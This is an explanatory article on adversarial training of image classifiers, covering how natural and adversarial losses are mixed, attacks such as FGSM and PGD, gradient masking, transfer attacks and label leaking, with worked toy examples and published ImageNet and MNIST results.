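# Mixing natural and adversarial loss in robust training: what it protects against and what it does not

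## What are adversarial examples, and how does training on them work?

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm makes small changes to the inputs, chosen to cause mistakes, and the model learns to label the altered inputs correctly. The first practical version trained on both ordinary and altered inputs, minimising a weighted sum of the losses on each. Later versions used only the altered inputs, which raised the question of how including ordinary ones helps or harms the model.

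Adversarial examples are older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to 1988 and to the linear spam filters of 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to produce adversarial examples for neural networks by following gradients. Gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values vary continuously, but they are harder to use on text because words are discrete.

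### Logits, loss and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Training also needs a single number for how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class y:

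L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

A toy classifier tells cats from dogs in images of four pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The dog logit is always 0, and the cat logit is 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3x₃ − 3x₄. One image of a cat has the pixels (0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5). Its cat logit is 0.6, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.65, and the loss is 0.44.

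The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, which in this toy example means a cat logit of 0. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The cat picture has a margin of 0.6 in logits and about 0.29 in probabilities (0.646 − 0.354). Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) define the margin on probabilities in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, while several attacks use logits.

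The logit margin often stands in for an input's distance to the decision boundary, but it can change while that distance stays the same. Suppose someone moves all four pixels of the cat picture in the most damaging directions. Each 0.01 of movement per pixel lowers the cat logit by 0.12, so the picture reaches the boundary after a movement of 0.05. Doubling every weight in the classifier would double the margin from 0.6 to 1.2, but every input would keep its label and the boundary would still be 0.05 away. No simple formula gives the distance for a deep network, so researchers use the margin to judge how exposed an input is.

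### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to an input that the model classifies correctly. A second input is an adversarial example if it lies within a distance ε of the first, it is valid (pixel values stay in their legal range), and the model assigns it to a different class.

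The number ε is the perturbation budget. In most work on mixing losses, it limits the maximum norm ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change the perturbation δ makes to any single pixel. A budget of 0.1 therefore lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by up to 0.1. Some papers scale pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 on the second scale is about 0.031 on the first.

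Without a budget the problem is meaningless, because the attacker could swap the cat for a dog. A budget can also be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. The maximum norm is also a convenience, since real attackers can rotate, crop or blur an image. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, say that resistance in this norm is not the end goal of secure machine learning.

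In the training literature, "adversarial example" often has a looser meaning: any output of the attack algorithm, whether or not the model gets it wrong. The adversarial loss is an average over all of these outputs, including the ones the model gets right.

Tiny changes to an input can matter because their effects add up across many input values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this using a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the model has n weights of average size m, moving each input value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε × m × n, so for fixed ε and m, the shift grows with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. With weights of average size 0.001 and an ε of only 0.01, the score can move by 1.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough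 to be vulnerable in the same way.

### One step or many

That argument leads straight to an attack. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, tells the attacker for each pixel whether raising it makes the loss go up or down. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign and spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In the toy cat example with ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the first and third pixels and raises the other two, which gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6). The cat logit falls from 0.6 to −0.6, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.65 to 0.35, and the loss rises from 0.44 to 1.04. For a linear classifier like this one, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more.

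Deep networks are only roughly linear, and only nearby. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore repeated the step with a small step size η, and after each step clipped every pixel back to within ε of its original value:

x′ₜ₊₁ = clip(x′ₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′ₜ, y))), starting from x′₀ = x

They named this the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget. "Projection" means bringing a point back into the permitted region, which in the maximum norm amounts to clipping.

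Taking several steps usually finds inputs with higher loss than taking one, because the gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and uses the entire budget as if the slope stayed the same. If the loss along some direction rises until a movement of 0.04 and then falls, a single step of 0.1 overshoots the peak, while an iterative attack with steps of 0.01 recomputes the slope and stays near it. The slope for one pixel can also change sign once other pixels have changed, and only an attack that recomputes the gradient will detect this. PGD can still settle on a local peak when a higher one exists elsewhere within the budget, so careful evaluators run it from many random starts. It also takes more computation than FGSM because each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

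### Who attacks, and how to keep score

FGSM and PGD as described are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but can send the model many queries and observe its outputs, or use a transfer attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the results to the target. This often works because models that learned the same task tend to make the same mistakes. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so resistance to white-box attacks is the stronger property.

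Two accuracies describe a model. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget, and it means little without those details. Another attack might succeed on a picture where this one failed, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful method is enough to break a defence, while defending it requires showing that no method can succeed.

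The most deceptive reason the number can be too high is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Multiplying all the toy classifier's weights by 100 causes this. The cat logit becomes 60, so the probability of "cat" differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁶. The computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient comes out as zero. FGSM then leaves the picture unchanged and finds no adversarial example. Yet the boundary has not moved, and the earlier perturbation still fools the model. Croce and Hein describe the same effect of large logits in real networks.

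Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones
- black-box attacks beat white-box attacks
- random guessing within the budget turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a much larger budget does not bring more successes, or an unlimited budget does not bring complete success

Training can unintentionally produce gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues show that a model trained against a one-step attack can reach the same low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss surface can become sharply curved around the training points, so that the single gradient step points in a poor direction for the attack.

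AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built, is the standard guard against such errors. It runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between logits, divided by another such difference, so that multiplying all logits by 100 does not change it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses queries instead of gradients, so masking gradients does not protect against it. Because the settings are fixed, authors cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best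 known figure from any attack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare models.

### Three training objectives

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average natural loss, meaning the loss on unaltered inputs. Nothing in that objective mentions an attacker, so there is little reason to expect the result to resist one. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker into the objective:

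min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the data. In the inner problem, the max, the attacker looks for the worst permitted perturbation of each input. In the outer problem, the min, the trainer adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even in those worst cases. This is the min-max objective of all-adversarial training. The mixed loss is between this objective and ordinary training, and puts a share a of the weight on the adversarial loss. In the table, "max" always means the maximum over perturbations within the budget, and the last column gives the loss on the toy cat at ε = 0.1.

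| Objective | What training minimises, on average over the data | Adversarial share a | Toy cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural loss alone | L(θ, x, y) | 0 | 0.44 |
| Mixed loss | (1 − a) · L(θ, x, y) + a · max L(θ, x + δ, y) | between 0 and 1 | 0.74 at a = 0.5 |
| All-adversarial training | max L(θ, x + δ, y) | 1 | 1.04 |

The min-max objective is appealing because a low value would amount to a guarantee. If the worst-case loss at some input is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the model assigns the true class more than half the probability everywhere within the budget, so no adversarial example exists there. But nobody can compute the inner maximum for a deep network, so training replaces it with the loss that FGSM or PGD finds, which may be well below the true worst case.

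In each training step, the algorithm draws a small batch of inputs, attacks them using the model's current parameters, computes the loss on the results, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that loss. For the mixed loss, it adds the weighted loss on the unaltered inputs before adjusting the parameters. It then attacks the next batch using the updated parameters, because the old perturbations were computed for the previous ones. The update treats each perturbation as fixed, even though changing the parameters would change the attack. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the function is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for neural networks, but they still treat the perturbations as fixed.

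The literature has no common symbol for the adversarial share, a, and papers use the same letters for different quantities. In the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, α multiplies the natural loss, so a = 1 − α, and an α of 0.9 would mean a mostly natural mixture. Zeng and colleagues write the mixed loss as natural loss plus λ times adversarial loss, so a = λ / (1 + λ). They use α for the strength with which their own scheme favours inputs that have small or negative margins. In Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, λ is the weight of one adversarial example relative to one clean example, so the share also depends on how many of each the batch contains. In many descriptions of PGD, including the survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Training*, α is the attack's step size. A coefficient of 0.3 can therefore mean quite different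 amounts of adversarial training, and comparing papers requires converting their coefficients to values of a.

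## How is the mixed loss built, and what do its coefficients control?

The mixed loss began as a mixture of training data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained on both the original training set and a pool of adversarial examples. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples to keep the network from memorising the old ones.

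They wanted better accuracy on ordinary inputs. They used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A small network trained with the pool misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the unaltered test digits. Networks of the same size had error rates of 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

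The method helped only when Szegedy and colleagues perturbed the outputs of the network's layers and trained the layers above on the results, with a separate pool for each layer. It was also slow, because every adversarial example needed its own run of L-BFGS, an iterative optimisation algorithm. Goodfellow and colleagues give this slowness as part of the reason nobody had experimented with the idea extensively.

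FGSM removed the cost, since it needs only one gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore drop the pool and write the adversarial examples straight into the training objective:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the natural loss, the second is the adversarial loss, and each image appears in both. Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5 in all their experiments, so the adversarial share was also 0.5. They note that other values may work better, but they did not explore further because their first guess worked well enough.

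Their results with hidden layers also differed from those of Szegedy and colleagues. When they perturbed hidden layers whose activations had no upper limit, the network learned to make those activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. Perturbing the input usually worked better, and the later versions of the mixed loss described here all perturb the input.

### The first use: fewer errors on ordinary digits

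Goodfellow and colleagues also presented the objective first as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting accidents of its training set. Their baseline was a maxout network trained with dropout. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The baseline's test error on MNIST was 0.94%. Adding the adversarial term with ε = 0.25 lowered this to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits, which could be due to chance.

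The second experiment is more convincing. It used 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and its error rose to 1.14%. With adversarial training, the error on held-out validation digits flattened out, so it didn't clearly show when to stop. The error on adversarial versions of those digits kept changing, so it was used to choose the number of passes through the data. The network was then retrained on all 60,000 digits. Four of five runs ended at 0.77% error and one at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%.

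The 0.782% error was the best published result for networks that receive the pixels without any information about their layout, although it was not statistically distinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. The drop from 1.14% means about 36 fewer misclassified digits, and results were similar across the five runs. However, the stopping rule changed along with the loss, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried random noise and L1 weight decay, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and neither reproduced the effect.

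The benefit did not appear on a larger task. Kurakin and colleagues trained Google's Inception v3 image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Natural accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6% when they added adversarial examples. They suggest that a regulariser helps when a model overfits a small dataset. ImageNet models still make many errors on their training images, so a further constraint can raise the training error by more than it narrows the gap between training and test error. On this account, the adversarial term acts as a regulariser on both datasets but helps only on MNIST, where the networks were overfitting.

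### The mixed loss in a linear classifier

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, shows exactly what the adversarial term adds, because a short formula gives the worst-case perturbation. Write the label y as +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The classifier computes the score w · x + b from the weights w and a constant b, and the margin in logits is M = y(w · x + b). The natural loss depends only on this margin:

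L = log(1 + exp(−M))

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w · δ). The attacker wants this change to be as negative as possible and may move each pixel by at most ε. For pixel j the best choice is δⱼ = −y · ε · sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Summed over all pixels, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM picks the same perturbation, because the gradient of the loss with respect to x is a positive number times −y · w. The mixed loss is therefore

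(1 − a) · log(1 + exp(−M)) + a · log(1 + exp(−(M − ε‖w‖₁)))

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives this form, with λ as the adversarial loss's share of the total weight. The adversarial loss that Goodfellow and colleagues print multiplies the penalty by y as well. That is correct for y = +1, but for y = −1 it would make the attack lower the classifier's loss.

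The toy cat classifier has weights (3, −3, 3, −3), so ‖w‖₁ is 12, and at ε = 0.1 the attacker can reduce any margin by 1.2. The table compares the earlier picture, a faint cat, with the clearest cat possible with four pixels. The last row gives the penalty that L1 weight decay adds to the loss. Here the penalty is 0.05‖w‖₁, where 0.05 is the product of a = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

| | Faint cat (0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) | Clear cat (1, 0, 1, 0) |
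|---|---|---|
| Margin in logits | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Margin after the attack | −0.6 | 4.8 |
| Natural loss | 0.437 | 0.0025 |
| Adversarial loss | 1.037 | 0.0082 |
| Mixed loss at a = 0.5 | 0.737 | 0.0053 |
| Extra loss from mixing | 0.300 | 0.0029 |
| Extra loss from L1 weight decay | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The attack reduces both margins by 1.2, but it raises the loss about a hundred times more for the faint cat. This is because mixing subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the logarithm, which is nearly flat once the margin is large. Weight decay adds its penalty outside the logarithm, so the full penalty applies to every picture.

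The training updates differ in the same way. Let p′ be the probability the model gives the true class after the attack. Differentiating the mixed loss shows that the penalty pulls each weight towards zero with strength a · ε · (1 − p′). This is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.646, or about 0.032, for the faint cat and about 0.0004 for the clear cat. L1 weight decay with coefficient aε pulls with strength 0.05 for every picture. The adversarial pull approaches this upper limit only as the attack drives p′ towards 0.

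Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call L1 weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training. They add that the adversarial penalty stays strong if the model is too simple to reach large margins, and that it then makes the underfitting worse. This is consistent with the later explanation of the ImageNet result.

With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the effect of an attack even more. It penalizes the weights of every class as if the attacker could perturb each class's score separately, but a single perturbation usually cannot be the worst case for all of them. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. An L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundred times smaller than that ε, was already too large and left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train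 but brought no benefit.

### When share and budget are interchangeable

For a deep network no such exact formula exists, but there is an approximation for small budgets. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the slope of the loss at the original image. If the loss were a straight line within the budget, the best attack in the maximum norm would raise it by ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. Putting this into the mixed loss gives

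(1 − a) · L + a · (L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁) = L + a · ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the case a = 0.5, where the penalty has weight ε/2. They also trained networks with this gradient penalty and with adversarial examples, and the results support the correspondence. The mixed loss then amounts to the natural loss plus a penalty for sensitivity to the input.

This penalty depends only on the product of the adversarial loss's weight a and the perturbation budget ε, so halving a and doubling ε leaves it unchanged. If a paper reports only one of the two values, readers can't tell how strong its adversarial training was.

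The equivalence breaks down as the budget grows, because the loss does not increase linearly with the perturbation. For the faint cat, a share of 0.5 with ε = 0.1 and a share of 1 with ε = 0.05 have the same product, so the approximation predicts an extra loss of 0.21 for both. The actual extra losses are 0.30 and 0.26. In a deep network the curvature can be much greater. A larger budget also exposes the model to perturbations outside the smaller one, and raising the share cannot add them.

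For a fixed budget, the share a sets the trade-off between natural and adversarial loss. A change to the model lowers the mixed loss if it reduces the natural loss by more than a/(1 − a) units for every unit it adds to the adversarial loss. This threshold is one unit at a = 0.5 and about 0.3 units at a = 0.23.

This rate matters only when the two losses conflict. The unaltered image is within the budget, so the true worst-case loss is never below the natural loss, and driving the worst-case loss to zero would also drive the natural loss to zero. A model with enough capacity and data to do that would end up with both losses at zero for any positive share.

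### The ImageNet recipe

Kurakin and colleagues needed a version that worked on a large network, and they wanted to set the number of adversarial examples separately from their weight. Their loss for a batch of m images, k of them adversarial, is

[ Σ L(clean images) + λ · Σ L(adversarial images) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

The first sum runs over m − k images and the second over k, with λ as the relative weight of each adversarial image. They used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3. One training step goes as follows:

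1. Draw 32 images from the training set.
2. Attack the first 16 using the network's current parameters, with a separately drawn ε for each image.
3. Put the altered images in the places of their originals and leave the other 16 alone.
4. Compute the weighted loss on these 32 images and update the parameters once.

The third step differs from the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, who used both versions of every image. Here each training step uses only one version of each image. If the order of the images is random, every image is equally likely to land in either half of the batch, so the average objective is still a mixed loss. Replacing half the batch takes 1.5 forward and backward passes per image on average, whereas pairing takes three (one for the attack and one for each version). The estimate is noisier, though, because the two losses in a given training step come from different images.

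The attack was also new. Instead of increasing the loss on the true class, it takes one step that makes the least likely class y_LL more likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

FGSM uses the true label, and Kurakin and colleagues found that a network can learn to recover the label from the perturbation.

They drew the perturbation budget ε at random because networks trained with a single value became robust only to that value. The draws came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, folded and cut off to lie between 0 and 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Small values are the most common, and the average is about 5.8. The strength of the training depends on ε as well as on the adversarial share, so the recipe is milder than you would expect from its maximum of 16.

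Training ran for about 150,000 steps, and the first 10,000 used only clean images. Kurakin and colleagues chose this delay mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Delays of up to 40,000 steps changed accuracy on clean images by no more than 0.2 points, but the longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4 points. The other regularisers were still useful alongside the adversarial term. Reducing weight decay, for example, lowered accuracy on both clean and adversarial images.

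### Half the batch, but 23% of the weight

The adversarial share in this loss is the weight on the adversarial images divided by the total weight:

a = λk / ((m − k) + λk) = (0.3 × 16) / (16 + 0.3 × 16) = 4.8 / 20.8 ≈ 0.23

Half of the images in each batch are adversarial, but they carry less than a quarter of the weight in the loss. Dividing by (m − k) + λk keeps the total weight at 1, so changing k or λ does not also rescale the updates.

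Software libraries define the coefficient differently. In *art.defences.trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source Python library Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, it is a "ratio", the proportion of each batch that the trainer replaces with adversarial versions. The default is 0.5. Because all images count equally, this ratio is also the adversarial loss's share of the total weight. TensorFlow's *Adversarial regularization for image classification*, a tutorial for Google's machine-learning library, multiplies the adversarial loss by a coefficient and adds the result to the natural loss. The coefficient defaults to 0.2 in TensorFlow, which makes the total weight 1.2 and the adversarial share 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

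| Source | Coefficient | Formula for a | Setting | Share a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | α, weight on the natural loss | 1 − α | α = 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | k of m images, each with weight λ | λk / (m − k + λk) | k = 16, m = 32, λ = 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Xue and colleagues | λ, weight on the adversarial loss | λ | λ = 0.5 in their logistic regression | 0.50 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | ratio, part of the batch replaced | ratio | 0.5 | 0.50 |
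| TensorFlow | multiplier μ on an added loss | μ / (1 + μ) | μ = 0.2 | 0.17 |

Kurakin and colleagues and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox both replace half of each batch with adversarial images, but the toolbox gives those images more than twice as much total weight as Kurakin and colleagues do.

Each loss's contribution to the total depends on its size as well as its share, so the adversarial loss can dominate even with a small share, because it is usually larger than the natural loss. The TensorFlow tutorial trains a small network on MNIST. In the first pass through the data, the natural part of the loss averages 0.134 and the weighted adversarial part 0.160. By the fifth pass, they are 0.016 and 0.038. With a share of 17%, the adversarial loss supplies 54% of the total in the first pass and 70% in the fifth. The network soon fits the ordinary digits, so most of the remaining loss is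 adversarial.

### Varying the number of adversarial images

Kurakin and colleagues varied k from 0 to 32 on ImageNet. They do not report whether λ stayed at 0.3, so the table converts each k twice, once for λ = 0.3 and once for equal weights. The robust accuracies are for the same one-step attack they used in training, with ε on the 0 to 255 scale.

| k (of 32) | Share a if λ = 0.3 | Share a if λ = 1 | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 2 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16 |
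|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.125 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few adversarial images. Including four in a batch of 32 raises robust accuracy at ε = 16 from 29.7% to 65.8%, more than three-quarters of the total improvement, without lowering natural accuracy. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is just under ±0.4 points, so the first three natural accuracies are effectively equal.

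Raising k from 16 to 32 lowers natural accuracy by 1.3 points and does not clearly improve robust accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues chose 16 as a reasonable compromise. They note that earlier work had replaced the whole batch with adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

How widely this result applies depends on λ, whose value is uncertain. If λ was 0.3, the compromise lies at an adversarial share of 0.23, and the sweep has no setting between 0.47 and 1. If λ was 1, the compromise is the even split of Goodfellow and colleagues. The k = 32 row is the same either way, because λ cancels when every image is adversarial.

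Varying k changes the mix of images in each batch as well as the adversarial share of the loss. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network by their average and spread over the current batch. Kurakin and colleagues found it important for each batch to contain both clean and adversarial images. At k = 32 the network sees no clean images once the adversarial phase begins, so its normalisation comes to fit only adversarial images, which may explain some of the lost natural accuracy. Varying λ with k fixed would have separated the two effects.

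From k = 16 upwards, the network's robust accuracy is higher at ε = 16 than at ε = 2. This could not happen under a true worst-case attack, because an attacker with the larger budget could use any of the smaller perturbations. The sweep therefore shows how the mixture affects resistance to one one-step attack, and Kurakin and colleagues found that this resistance largely disappears when the attack takes several steps.

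## Which attacks does a model trained on the mixed loss withstand?

The first networks trained on the mixed loss resisted one-step attacks like those used in training, but most of that resistance disappeared when the attacker took several small steps. This could be because the attack used to make the adversarial training examples was weak, or because part of the loss came from unaltered images. Goodfellow et al. and Kurakin et al. used both the weak attack and unaltered images, so their results don't show which was responsible. Later networks trained with the weak attack but without unaltered images failed in the same way.

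### Gains against one-step attacks

On MNIST, an ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits generated by FGSM with ε = 0.25. Training on an even mixture of natural and adversarial loss reduced the error to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained control networks on random noise of the same size. Their error under FGSM was still 86.2% when the training noise moved every pixel up or down by exactly ε, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε. The effects of random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out, whereas FGSM uses the gradient to set the direction of each change so that the effects add up. The network therefore had to train on perturbations that followed the gradient to resist the attack.

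An error of 17.9% is still more than twenty times the network's error on unaltered digits. In the remaining mistakes, the network gave the wrong class an average probability of 81.4%, so rejecting uncertain predictions would not have caught most of them.

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues raised accuracy under their one-step attack from about 27–31% to about 74%, while natural accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. A deeper network reached about 75% under the attack and lost 0.6 points of natural accuracy. The table compares these gains with the same network's results under iterative attacks, with ε on the 0 to 255 scale. The adversarial share of the mixed loss is about 0.23, as calculated above.

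| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | Natural loss | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| | Mixed loss | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Several steps towards the least likely class | Natural loss | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| | Mixed loss | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Several steps away from the true class | Natural loss | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
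| | Mixed loss | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

### Several small steps

The iterative least-likely-class attack repeats the training attack in steps of one pixel value. At ε = 4 it takes five steps, which cut the mixed-loss network's accuracy from 74.0% to 7.5%. The network trained on natural loss alone scored 5.5%. At ε = 16 the mixed-loss network scored 1.5% and the natural-loss network 0.7%, so adversarial training gave almost no protection.

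Against the basic iterative method, which moves away from the true class, the mixed-loss network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget. The scores of around 25% don't indicate robustness in either network. At ε = 16 the ordinary network scored 25.9% under this attack but 0.7% under the least-likely-class attack with the same budget, so the basic iterative method failed to find adversarial examples for many images that had them.

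Kurakin and colleagues also tried adding iterative examples to the training batches. This took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust, and noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. When they doubled the width of the network's layers, accuracy under one-step attacks came close to accuracy on clean images, but no network they trained came close under iterative attacks.

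Mixed-loss training works better on MNIST. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) used the ImageNet recipe to train a 20-layer network on MNIST and tested it at ε = 0.3. It scored 94.5% under FGSM and 60.2% under the basic iterative method, compared with 0% for an ordinary network under the iterative method. They then added a penalty on the difference between the network's internal representations of a clean image and its adversarial version. Accuracy under the basic iterative method rose to almost 89%, even though the training attack still took one step and the batches still contained clean images. A network trained partly on clean images can therefore still resist an iterative attack substantially, at least on a dataset as easy as MNIST.

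### Attacks transferred from other models

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that a model trained on the mixed loss has some indirect protection against attackers who can't see its parameters, because the iterative attacks it can't withstand transfer poorly between networks. They attacked one ordinary ImageNet network at ε = 16, kept the adversarial images that fooled it, and counted how many also fooled a second network. The share was 47–59% for FGSM, 30–46% for the basic iterative method, and 9–15% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. Iterative attacks may transfer less often because they fit the perturbation closely to one network's parameters.

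However, their transfer tests used only ordinary networks. Na and colleagues repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on the mixed loss. A mixed-loss network correctly classified 55.8% of the iterative examples computed on an ordinary network, but only 28.5% of those computed on a second mixed-loss network trained from a different random start. The perturbations computed on the two mixed-loss networks resembled each other. An attacker who knows how the target was trained can therefore attack it more effectively by training a substitute the same way, without seeing the target's parameters.

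One-step examples showed the opposite pattern. The mixed-loss network correctly classified 82.7% of FGSM examples from its sister network but only 66.7% of those from an ordinary network, so the FGSM perturbations computed on a mixed-loss network were weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a slighter version of this pattern on MNIST, where their mixed-loss network had an error of 17.9% when attacked directly and 19.6% on examples transferred from the original network. A black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack is a symptom of gradient masking. Examples computed on the mixed-loss network gave the original network an error of only 40.9%, less than half of its 89.4% under direct attack.

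### Label leaking

FGSM can also overstate robustness because it uses the correct label to build adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues trained one ImageNet network on FGSM examples and another on one-step least-likely-class examples, then tested each network against the attack it was trained on.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
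| FGSM, using the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM network was up to 12 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. A competent attack could not raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

Kurakin and colleagues call the effect label leaking. The pattern of an FGSM perturbation depends on the true label. In the toy classifier of cats and dogs, FGSM lowers the first and third pixels of every cat and raises them for every dog. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to predict the label from such patterns. By their definition, a label has leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example built using the true label but misclassifies one built without it.

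Label leaking inflates robust accuracy because the evaluator counts each leaked label as an attack that the network withstood. A real attacker has no reason to leave a clue to the label in the image. Leaking can also go unnoticed when robust accuracy stays below natural accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. A much larger number of genuine errors had hidden them.

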